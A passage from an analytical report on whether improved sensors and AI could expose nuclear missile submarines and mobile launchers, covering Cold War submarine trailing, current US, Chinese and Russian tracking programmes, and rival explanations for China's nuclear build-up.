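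A follower that loses contact has to find the boat again quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) could be anywhere in a circle of 270 square kilometres after an hour. After a day the circle covers about 155,000 square kilometres, almost a third of the patrol area in the example.

Modern missile submarines are so quiet that their crews can fail to notice each other even at close range. In 2009, Britain's HMS *Vanguard* and France's *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic.

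### The Cold War cycle

American submarines once followed Soviet missile boats for whole patrols. The early Soviet boats carried short-range missiles, so they had to approach the American coast. Those based in the western Soviet Union first had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy laid a network of seabed hydrophones, called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), that used the deep sound channel to detect submarines hundreds of miles away.

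SOSUS gave only a rough position. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green) describes how the Navy used it to direct patrol aircraft and quiet attack submarines to the right area. An attack submarine would pick up the Soviet boat as it crossed the barrier and follow it. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American submarine hunting.

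Moscow was well informed about American operations because it ran a spy ring inside the US Navy. In the 1970s it introduced the Delta class, submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home, so they no longer had to cross the SOSUS barrier. They could patrol in bastions, areas near the coast that Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines defended. Much of this water was too shallow for the deep sound channel, so even the fairly loud Deltas were hard to hear from far away.

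The US Navy then had to go into the bastions. It waited outside Soviet ports to trail boats as they left, so that it did not have to search for them. It built ships that towed very long, sensitive hydrophone arrays, and devices that could form a temporary listening network near a bastion. American intelligence reportedly also tapped Soviet naval cables on the floor of the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. In 1986 the Navy announced that it would attack Soviet missile submarines from the start of a conventional war.

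Soviet commanders countered trailing with a tactic that American analysts called delousing. A missile boat would pass through an area full of friendly sensors so that they could detect any submarine behind it. Soviet builders also closed much of the noise gap with American submarines. Some versions of their Akula attack submarine were about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class. Cote calls the period from 1980 to 1990 "acoustic parity".

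It is still uncertain how much of the Soviet fleet the United States could have destroyed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Long and Green take this as strong evidence that submarines were less safe than civilian analysts believed. Jeremiah was in a position to know, but he was describing his own command's success, and much of the intelligence that could confirm his account is still secret. The United States also had far more attack submarines then, with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 compared with 50 in 2022.

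### Quiet fleets and noisier ones

American missile submarines rely on never being found. The Ohio-class boats are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the boats can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of targets in Russia. They need no escorts, which frees the Navy's other ships for other work. Their replacement, the Columbia class, has been the Navy's top shipbuilding priority since 2013.

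Russia's newer Borei class may be approaching American levels of quietness. In 2009 American naval intelligence judged it slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk, a Russian attack submarine. In 2021 an American general described the Severodvinsk as nearly on a par with America's attack submarines. Neither judgement compares the Borei directly with American submarines, and officials asking Congress for money have some reason to rate a rival's submarines highly.

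The quietness of China's missile submarines is harder to judge. The same 2009 assessment rated the Jin class, China's current missile submarine, as easier to detect than the Akula. Chinese writers claimed that the Jin was as quiet as the Los Angeles class and that later versions were even quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began.

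Russia and China still keep their missile submarines mainly in bastions, which are defended waters near their own coasts, partly because American allies can watch the routes to the open ocean. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China and Yellow Seas. An attacker knows roughly where to look but has to search waters full of the defender's sensors, which may detect the attacker first.

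The odds depend on how quickly each side finds the other. Suppose an attack submarine needs an average of 300 days to find a missile boat, and the defender's sensors need an average of 100 days to find the attack submarine. The chance that the attack submarine is found first is (1/100) ÷ (1/100 + 1/300), or 75 per cent. If the defender doubles its sensors and halves its search time, the chance rises to 86 per cent. The defender can add sensors close to home much more cheaply than the attacker can add nuclear submarines.

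### Machine learning and sonar data

Recent predictions of "transparent oceans" rely on several new or improved sensors and on AI to combine their data. David Stupples, a British engineer cited by Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The Guardian described a "drumbeat of declarations" about such technologies in 2025 and noted that much of it was speculative and most came from China.

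*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) tested these predictions for quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Better software may have only a modest effect. Suppose it lets a sonar recognise a sound half as strong as before. If sound spreads equally in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the sonar's range increases by 41 per cent. That would shorten the search in the earlier example from ten months to about seven. A new submarine that made half as much noise would cancel the gain.

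Software also cannot recover information that the ocean has destroyed. As sound scatters and fades, the signals that reach different hydrophones stop matching, which limits how much a program gains by combining them. Engineers can get more out of weak signals by merging raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a target is present. But this requires sending far more data than a short report of each contact would. Wireless communication is slow underwater, so the network needs cables, which an enemy can cut.

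With many sensors, the tracking program has to match contacts that come from the same submarine. It may join several false alarms into a convincing track of a boat that doesn't exist. Stefanick points to theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs fail even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs from one system to another, but a defender can push an attacker's system towards it by adding noise and decoys.

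### Underwater drones and seabed networks

Drones could increase the number of craft hunting submarines without the cost of more nuclear submarines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental American military technology, has worked on SHARK, a drone for tracking submarines, and Manta Ray, a long-range drone. The US Navy has tested a small flying drone that lands on the water, listens with sonar and takes off again to follow its target. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that none of these systems had yet been proven in operational use.

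The main difficulty in tracking missile submarines with drones is endurance. A missile submarine can keep moving for months on its reactor, while a battery-powered drone soon has to recharge. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match the submarine's speed and endurance. Several slower drones could take turns, but they would have to communicate, and their signals could expose them. Small drones also carry short hydrophone arrays, which are less sensitive than long ones.

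A rival could also attach a tracking device to the submarine, as with trucks. But the submarine's owner could probably detect any signal strong enough to reach the rival. The owner can also guard its ports and inspect hulls with underwater robots, which already exist for civilian ships.

Fixed sensors suit straits and harbour approaches better than the open sea. They can run for years on power from the shore and don't have to keep up with their target. They would be most useful against a submarine that has to pass a known point, and only while it is within range.

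### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have used this distortion to detect submarines since the Second World War. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the range. Navies also treat their hulls to reduce it by perhaps 95 to 99 per cent. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a conventional instrument can detect a treated submarine at a few hundred metres.

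Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of very small physical systems to measure weak fields. One type, the SQUID, can measure a magnetic field about 1,000 times weaker than a conventional instrument. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, this extends the range only tenfold, to a few kilometres. An instrument at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometres. Even these ranges assume that engineers can filter out most of the noise from natural changes in the Earth's field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the weakest signals a SQUID can measure.

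Fetter and Sankaran calculated that, using reliable sensors with a 5-kilometre range, scanning the whole American patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft drones flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater drones. Those numbers are comparable to all the commercial aircraft in flight and all the ships at sea, respectively, at any moment. A submarine would still have many hours to move between daily scans.

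A line of about 25 of the same sensors could monitor a strait as wide as Miyako. The submarine's owner could respond by deploying hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each boat, some to imitate its magnetic field and others to drown it out. Decoys would work less well against sensors that measure gravity, but those sensors would have a range of a few hundred metres at best. The hull's electric fields are detectable only at shorter range, because they fade into natural noise within tens of metres.

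### Lasers and wakes seen from space

Satellites could avoid the numbers problem, because one satellite passes over a large part of the ocean every day. The most detailed recent case for them is Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), an essay on an independent blog. He proposes two methods, laser sounding and radar detection of wakes.

Laser sounding measures how long a pulse of light takes to return. Blue-green light penetrates seawater best, and a pulse that hits a submarine comes back sooner than one that continues into deeper water. Pimpale puts the current limit at about 200 metres deep and reports that China is trying to reach 500. Submarines can often go deeper, and clouds and sea ice block the light entirely.

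Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. This would work better against one boat than against a fleet. If five boats were each under clear sky half the time, independently of one another, all five would be under clear sky at once about 3 per cent of the time, or 11 days a year. The attacker would also need all five to be shallow enough, with a laser passing over each, at nearly the same moment.

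A moving submarine pushes water aside, and some of the disturbance may reach the surface as waves. Radar cannot detect the boat itself, but it can look for this wake through cloud and at night. Pimpale expects the United States or China could have continuous radar coverage by 2030, and suggests that either might secretly add radar to its communication satellites.

Fetter and Sankaran doubt that a submarine would make waves the radar could detect. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. A satellite might detect these in its sharp mode if its operators already knew where to point it, but its resolution in the wide mode is about ten times worse. The waves also shrink rapidly as the submarine slows down or goes deeper. They estimate that a submarine travelling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves.

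More satellites don't help if the waves are too small to detect. Pimpale accepts that wakes are easiest to find when a boat is shallow or fast. His argument is strongest for the Yellow Sea, which is at most about 140 metres deep, but even there a captain can slow down to make the wake harder to find. Stefanick finds some evidence that radar can detect submarine effects under certain conditions, but none that it can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow boats. His agreement with Fetter and Sankaran is not fully independent support, because they took their wave figures from his 1987 book. The physics of the waves has not changed since then, but better processing could make smaller waves detectable.

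Pimpale agrees that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that no single sensor will be decisive. But he estimates that in the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could build the necessary combination of satellites, drones and other sensors in two to four years, provided that AI could automate much of the design and production. This estimate is a judgement about how fast AI could speed up engineering, and he admits that AI may speed up factory production least.

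### How navies protect their boats

Better sonar also helps the defender. In a bastion, the defender can use loud active sonar without worrying about revealing itself, and can place silent receivers far from the transmitter. An intruder hears the pulses but does not know where the receivers are, so it can't be sure which way to turn. The first detections can then guide aircraft and helicopters to the intruder. According to Stefanick, such advantages mean new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than threaten them over the next 20 years and beyond.

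Decoy drones make the intruder's work harder. The Russian design bureau Rubin has presented one called Surrogat-V, with a stated range of 1,400 kilometres. Rubin says it can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail, but no independent source has confirmed how well it works. A decoy can play a recording of a real boat. In shallow water the higher frequencies fade first, so a distant listener loses some of the details that could reveal the fake. If four decoys accompany each missile boat, four-fifths of the intruder's contacts may be false, and each false contact it pursues gives the defender more time to find it.

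Noise from ordinary shipping helps hide submarines without any effort by the navy. Underwater noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity. This makes it harder for an American submarine to hear a Russian one, but it also hampers Russia's passive sensors.

Escorts tie up more of a navy's forces than any other protection, because a ship or attack submarine that guards a bastion cannot fight elsewhere. This is one reason for Russia and China to prefer mines, drones and seabed sensors. Such defences put enemy vessels at risk even when they are not hunting missile submarines, and an American submarine that enters a bastion to attack ordinary warships may appear to be hunting the missile submarines there.

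Navies can also interfere with the other side's seabed sensors. A listening network depends on its cables, and Russia has developed special equipment for disrupting such systems. In 2021 an unexplained cable cut disconnected a Norwegian underwater surveillance network. In wartime, an attack on a few cables might open a gap through which several submarines could leave a bastion. The network's operator would notice the gap but might not know which submarines had passed through it.

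### National programmes

China's undersea build-up is the fastest, and Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, calls it arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. In 2017, Chinese state media announced that China would spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. ThreatBeat's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a more ambitious plan for a five-layer network that would extend tracking across several seas and oceans.

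Chinese articles have claimed that such a network could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, whose analysis Asia Times summarises, reply that this would take several connected layers of active and passive sensors and probably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. China can build such layers near its own coast but would have much more trouble doing so in the Atlantic, where many American missile boats patrol.

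Russia has been building a seabed system called Harmony, which combines active and passive sonar and had a control centre on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya by 2016. In August 2025 the Russian and Chinese navies shared tracking data in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave submarines nowhere to hide. The target was cooperating, so the exercise is weak evidence that the two navies could find an American submarine in the open ocean.

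The United States and its allies are investing in both missile submarines and ways to find submarines. The United States has the Columbia class and the DARPA drones. Britain's 2025 defence review set out Atlantic Bastion, a planned network of drones, sensors, ships and aircraft to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. In September 2025 Australia committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of large underwater drones called Ghost Shark. The British and Australian programmes both have uses in ordinary naval warfare, and neither government has presented its programme as a way to disarm a nuclear power.

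### Britain and France

Britain and France have no land-based missiles to fall back on if an enemy finds their submarines. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but an enemy would know where they are based. Britain has only its four submarines, and one is normally on patrol.

A single boat is more vulnerable than a fleet, even if each boat is equally hard to find, because the attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose an enemy can track any given boat 5 per cent of the time. It would know the position of a lone British submarine on about 18 days a year and could wait for one of them. If two boats were at sea and the chances of tracking each were independent, it would know both positions at once for less than one day a year, and with eight boats it would almost never know all their positions at once.

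A missile submarine is probably in most danger when it leaves port, because a hunter waiting outside can follow it without having to search. Each country has a single home base for its missile submarines, so an enemy knows where to wait. The navies can respond with the Soviet method of delousing, using their own attack submarines, aircraft and seabed sensors to detect a follower before the missile submarine reaches deep water.

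A second boat on patrol would help Britain more than almost any improvement to the first, but a fleet of four cannot keep two at sea indefinitely, because the others need repairs and their crews need rest. If concealment failed, Britain would have to buy more submarines, build another kind of nuclear force or rely more heavily on American weapons, and the first two would take many years. In the meantime, an enemy that thought it had found the patrolling boat would still have to be certain it was not following a decoy, because a mistake would leave a submarine with about 40 warheads at sea.

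## How the United States, China and Russia drive one another

Unlike China and Russia, the United States has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, so its rivals mostly use their sensors to look for American ships, aircraft and bases. But all three countries are spending heavily on finding moving targets.

### Two motives for the hunt

In 2020, Bracken gave two reasons for this spending. Armed forces want to destroy mobile missiles that could harm them, and governments fear falling behind a rival in the military use of AI and other digital technology. He thinks it is this fear that drives the arms race among the major powers.

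These motives lead to different behaviour. A military that only wanted to destroy launchers would spend less if it learned that cheap decoys could defeat the search. A government that feared falling behind would keep spending as long as its rival did, even if nobody could find the launchers. Its engineers would still learn to combine satellite images, intercepted signals and software, and to get the result to a weapon in time. They could use the same methods against ships or air defences. Bracken calls the hunt an "exemplar", meaning a hard task that shows what the technology can do.

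Governments have been fairly open about their fear of falling behind. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The 2019 summary of the Pentagon's first AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason for the United States to invest. But these statements are about AI in general, so they do not show how much of the rivalry involves hunting missiles.

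Bracken's ranking of the two motives is his own judgement. He talked to American and British nuclear planners and found them very worried about tracking and cyberattacks. Those conversations are better evidence about the United States and Britain than about China or Russia.

### Systems with more than one possible target

A government that builds a system to find ships, air defences or North Korean launchers also gains some ability to find another major power's nuclear missiles. This dual-use problem arises first from the satellites' orbits. A constellation that returns to Pyongyang every ten minutes returns about as often to everywhere else at the same latitude. Pyongyang is at 39 degrees north, and China's silo fields near Yumen and Hami are at about 40 and 42 degrees. American satellites that watch North Korea closely therefore watch much of northern China just as closely.

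Most of Russia's mobile missile bases lie between 52 and 58 degrees north. A satellite that never goes beyond 40 degrees north can still cover North Korea, but most of the Russian bases would be at or beyond the edge of what its sensors could see. Other countries can observe a satellite's orbit, so the United States could use such orbits to show that a particular constellation was poorly suited to use against Russia, but it has no similar way to reassure China.

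China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can hit ships as well as targets on land. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect their aircraft carriers. SIPRI estimates that about a third of China's 300 intermediate-range launchers have a nuclear role. If American forces destroyed 60 per cent of the 300 without knowing which were nuclear, China would lose about 60 nuclear launchers in what Washington regarded as a conventional campaign.

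Software makes the purpose of a tracking system even harder to verify. In the Cold War, countries could count missiles by satellite, though with difficulty, but Bracken points out that a photograph of a data centre does not show what work is done inside. The United States could promise not to search for Chinese nuclear launchers, but China could not check which vehicles the software was designed to find, and the United States could break the promise by changing the software, without any visible change to the satellites.

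Two American descriptions of the new satellites do not mention nuclear missiles but are broad enough to include them. HigherGov's *Ground Moving Target Indicator (GMTI)*, which summarises the 2026 budget request, describes radar satellites that would track targets on land and at sea to support "dynamic targeting and long-range strike operations", especially in heavily defended areas. *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force press release, quotes Colonel Nathaniel Peace as saying the system would help American commanders "hold any adversary at risk".

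### American tracking programmes

A 2018 Reuters report is the most direct public evidence that the United States wanted to use AI against mobile nuclear missiles. The report, as published in The Japan Times, described a secret Pentagon research effort to predict the launch of nuclear-capable missiles and to track and target mobile launchers "in North Korea and elsewhere". More than half a dozen people, including American officials, told Reuters anonymously about several classified programmes. The few public details were in the Pentagon budget, obscured by jargon.

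This is probably the research effort that Fetter and Sankaran mention. The word "elsewhere" does not make clear whether China and Russia were among the intended targets. Because the work was secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of it went into Maven or the later satellite programmes.

The satellite programmes are much better documented. The United States has wanted for decades to track moving vehicles from orbit, and Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* traces the idea to Discoverer II, a late-1990s project. In September 2026 it reported that Northrop Grumman was building the ground-tracking system. Air Force leaders claimed to have the old technical problems under much better control, but did not explain how.

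Officials have made confusing statements about when these satellites would be ready. In 2025 a senior Space Force officer said that the first ground-tracking satellites would launch within a year. A spokesperson then told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first dedicated ones would not launch until 2028. The earlier satellites could help with tracking, the spokesperson said, but had mainly been built for other purposes. Machi's *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* reports that in May 2026 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, confirmed that its hundreds of satellites in low orbit were supporting the work. The United States therefore already has some ability to track vehicles from orbit, but the specialised system is at least two years away.

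The Space Force set up its first squadron for this work in North Dakota on 31 July 2026. Ayre describes a planned constellation of hundreds of satellites that would provide continuous surveillance of land, sea and air. The squadron is small, with 45 posts planned for 2027 and 61 for 2028, about half of them for intelligence staff. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, so 61 posts would put about a dozen people on duty at a time. They would have to rely on software and other agencies to search the images. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is developing new analytic tools for targeting.

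The table shows what the Space Force received for 2026 and requested for 2027. The research figures come from the Department of the Air Force's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, and the others from Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026).

| Purpose | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on tracking moving targets | $854 million | $1.06 billion |
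| Buying satellites to track targets on the ground | $189 million | $1.02 billion |
| Buying satellites to track aircraft | none requested in this budget line | $7.06 billion |

Most of the money is for satellites meant to track aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract for a constellation of these satellites, as Space Systems Command announced in *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*. Three other companies received $615 million in a second round, and the Space Force wants a working constellation by 2028, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards $615M for Second Round of Aircraft-Tracking Satellite Contracts*.

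The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported the research request in June, in an item that Hindusthan Samachar carried as *US Space Force Seeks $1.06Bln for Space-Based Target Tracking in FY2027*. Of the research money, $253 million was for tracking targets on land and at sea. Adding the $1.02 billion for satellites gives about $1.3 billion, or a seventh of the $9.1 billion in the table's last column. The actual share could be much larger or smaller because the NRO's contribution is secret. About 86 per cent of the $9.1 billion depended on a special budget bill that Congress might not pass.

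Much of the money comes from Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence of the United States. In testimony to Congress in April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) listed better tracking of moving targets and space-based interceptors as parts of the same expansion. Chinese and Russian planners therefore have to consider that the United States is developing ways to find their launchers before a war and to shoot down the missiles that survive.

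### Chinese and Russian surveillance

China has the second-largest programme. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese surveillance and reconnaissance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018. One of them, Yaogan-41, has observed the region from geostationary orbit since December 2023. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays above the same point on the equator, so it can observe the region continuously except at night and under cloud.

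Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated Yaogan-41's resolution at about 2.5 metres. An aircraft carrier would be about 130 pixels long in its images, but a 20-metre launcher would be only eight. This fits Bracken's view that China mainly wants to track ships and aircraft. China's government said the satellite was for land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief. The satellite could also do these jobs, and neither Washington nor Beijing can verify what the other's satellites are for.

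China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become increasingly "intelligent", the Chinese military's term for the use of AI. This shows what the armed forces want, but not how well their software recognises targets. The United States also has few nuclear targets that such software could help find, because its silos do not move and satellites cannot see submarines at sea. Better surveillance would mostly help China find bombers on distant airfields and submarines in port.

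Russia has far fewer satellites. Its Lotos and Pion satellites intercept radio and radar signals, and Pion also carries a radar for finding ships. The newer Kondor satellites make radar images. In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Chinese company, Spacety, for supplying radar images of Ukraine to the Wagner mercenary group, which suggests that Russia's own satellites were not meeting the demand.

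According to Bracken, Russia concentrates on disrupting NATO's ability to send forces to Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine. Its military use of AI also focuses on the battlefield. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for targets by itself. Such a drone threatens vehicles near the front but does not affect American nuclear forces.

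### Russia's response

Russia has kept its mobile missiles and added weapons that reach their targets in unusual ways. In March 2018, Putin presented a glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. He said they were Russia's answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The designs fit his explanation. The glider manoeuvres, the cruise missile flies low and the torpedo travels underwater, which would help them get past interceptors but would not help hide their launchers.

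Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, also focuses mainly on threats other than tracking. Its list of dangers includes missile defences, precise conventional weapons and strike weapons in space, but not surveillance satellites as such. Official statements therefore suggest that Russia developed its new delivery systems in response to missile defence, and there is little sign that tracking played a part.

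Russian officials have named tracking as the reason for a different weapon, a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet. In December 2019 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said Peresvet lasers had gone on duty with mobile missile divisions to cover their movements. Yury Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, said in 2022 that the laser could blind reconnaissance satellites up to 1,500 kilometres above the Earth. No independent test has confirmed this range. Lasers that dazzle cameras also do not blind radar satellites, which the United States is now building in large numbers.

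The reasons for Russia's anti-satellite weapons are more mixed. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. That warning is a documented response to satellites, but it concerned a conventional war rather than the safety of Russia's missile launchers.

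In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. One nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many satellites, including Russia's own, whereas an ordinary interceptor destroys one at a time. Such a weapon would make sense against a constellation of hundreds of satellites, but no Russian official has given this reason, so the connection with American tracking is an inference.

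### How the United States protects its satellites and forces

The United States is moving its sensors into orbit partly because its rivals have made the air more dangerous. The Air Force has retired its E-8C radar aircraft, which tracked vehicles on the ground. According to Breaking Defense, the new satellites are meant to fill the gap and can withstand enemy threats better than aircraft. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* gives the same reason for the broader move to orbit.

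Replacing radar aircraft with satellites exposes more of China and Russia, perhaps unintentionally. Their air defences kept the aircraft near the border, but a satellite can see the interior, where both countries keep many of their launchers. Air defences built to protect against a conventional attack have therefore encouraged the United States to buy sensors that are more useful against nuclear missiles.

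The satellites also need protection. China showed in 2007 that it could destroy one with a missile, and the United States has responded by relying on larger numbers of satellites and watching other countries' satellites more closely. The 2027 budget request includes $1.6 billion for tracking objects in space. In September 2026 the Space Force ordered two prototype satellites to photograph other satellites more than 22,000 miles above the Earth, according to Military Times' *Space Force picks two companies to build new ‘space-to-space’ satellites by 2028* (2026). The head of one of the companies said that the United States could no longer rely on a few very expensive satellites because its adversaries' spacecraft were becoming more capable. His company would benefit from selling more satellites, but military officials make the same argument.

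The nominee to lead the US Space Force named two main priorities for deterrence: tracking moving targets from orbit and being able to disrupt China's military space systems (Wolfe, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). With both capabilities, the United States could see Chinese launchers while limiting China's view of American forces. China would then have more reason to attack American satellites early in a war.

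The new American nuclear weapons have much less to do with tracking. The Air Force requested $4.5 billion to develop Sentinel, which will replace the existing silo-based missiles. Russia already knows where the silos are, so better tracking would hardly change how vulnerable they are. The $2.2 billion requested for a new airborne command centre is more closely related to tracking, because such an aircraft survives by staying in the air, where an enemy must track it to attack it. But the United States has had such aircraft since the Cold War, long before anyone could track them from orbit.

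### China's build-up

China has changed its forces more than the other two powers. According to the Pentagon, its stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to just over 600 in 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600, with more in production. In 2019 American defence intelligence had expected China's force only to double over ten years.

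Most of these warheads are not ready for immediate use. SIPRI estimates that about 34 are on missiles or at bomber bases, compared with roughly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. No treaty has limited any of the three arsenals since New START, the last agreement on American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

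The silos are the most visible part of the expansion. The U.S. Department of Defense judged in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the missiles in China's three new silo fields belonged to the DF-31 family. It considered them "very likely" intended for early-warning counterstrike, its term for a Chinese form of launch on warning, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025).

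China also has sensors that could support such a posture. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes (quoted in Erickson, 2025). If the missile took 30 minutes to arrive, China's leaders would have at most 26 or 27 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and get the order to the crews. They would have less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

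China is still adding mobile missiles. UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian summary of testimony by the head of American defence intelligence, reports that China added 50 DF-26 missiles in 2025, bringing the total to 550. The number of Chinese intercontinental missiles remained at about 400 but could reach 700 by 2035.

### How silos could be an answer to tracking

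If better surveillance means a state no longer trusts its mobile launchers to stay hidden, it might prefer silos, even though they are easy to find in satellite photographs. It can fire from silos quickly on warning of an attack, and an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead on each silo, whether or not it contains a missile.

Suppose China had 100 missiles spread secretly among its 343 silos, and the United States attacked each silo with one warhead that had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. About 34 silos would survive, with about ten missiles in them. With two warheads per silo, the attack would use 686 warheads and leave about one missile. The empty silos would force the United States to use many more warheads, but they would not guarantee retaliation unless China fired before the warheads arrived.

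This fits Bracken's 2020 suggestion that China's expected nuclear growth "may reflect" its understanding of AI-directed search. Silos also have advantages unrelated to tracking. They are simpler to operate than mobile launchers, and China can put many missiles in silos without training a mobile unit for each one.

### What official and expert writing shows

China's government does not name surveillance as a reason for the build-up or accept that it is in an arms race. After the Pentagon report, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China kept its forces "at the minimum level required by national security", according to The Edge Singapore. China used similar language in a 2026 document for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first, according to Zee News' *7 ठिकानों पर सीक्रेट कंस्ट्रक्शन, चीन में न्यूक्लियर साइट्स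 का सॉलिड एक्शन*.

The number of warheads that counts as a "minimum" depends on the enemy's capabilities. A government that wanted 20 warheads to reach their targets would need a larger arsenal if its enemy became better at finding launchers or built better missile defences. The table uses invented percentages to show that either change could justify an increase from 200 to 1,000 warheads.

| Situation | Warheads | Destroyed before launch | Survivors | Intercepted in flight | Warheads that arrive |
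|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 90% | 20 | none | 20 |
| Better tracking | 1,000 | 98% | 20 | none | 20 |
| Better missile defence | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |

The size of the stockpile therefore cannot show which threat China's planners had in mind. The two threats may also combine. Bracken recalls that in the 1980s the Soviet leadership feared the combination of American multiple-warhead missiles, better accuracy, planned missile defences and submarine hunting. He expects a combination of new technologies to cause similar fear today.

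Chinese experts were thinking about tracking long before the silos appeared. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, which the physicist Li Bin published in *Science & Global Security* in 2007, examined whether planned American radar satellites could follow China's launchers. The article does not show that China's leaders approved the silo fields because of concerns about tracking.

The Soviet document that Podvig translated is a clearer precedent. It describes plans for stronger silos, which the Soviets made because they expected satellites to endanger mobile missiles. Expected surveillance can therefore lead a nuclear power to plan a return to silos before the satellites are in orbit. Whether China reasoned the same way is unknown.

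### Rival explanations for China's build-up

Hui Zhang, an expert on China's nuclear programme, concludes from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. China built its 1980s force to counter the Soviet Union and now faces the United States. In Zhang's view, China has kept its old strategy but needs more weapons to carry it out.

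Surveillance could still matter under Zhang's explanation, because the United States, China's new adversary, also has the most capable satellites. But it would be only one of several American advantages, along with missile defences and a large nuclear arsenal. If political relations had stayed good, the same satellites might have worried Beijing much less.

A possible war over Taiwan could also explain much of the expansion. According to War on the Rocks, Xi Jinping wants China to be able by the end of 2027 to win such a war, even if the United States took part. A larger nuclear force might discourage Washington from intervening or threatening to use nuclear weapons. American defence intelligence makes a similar argument about China's growing nuclear readiness, according to UNIAN. This explanation fits the DF-26 especially well, since most of its likely targets are in the region.

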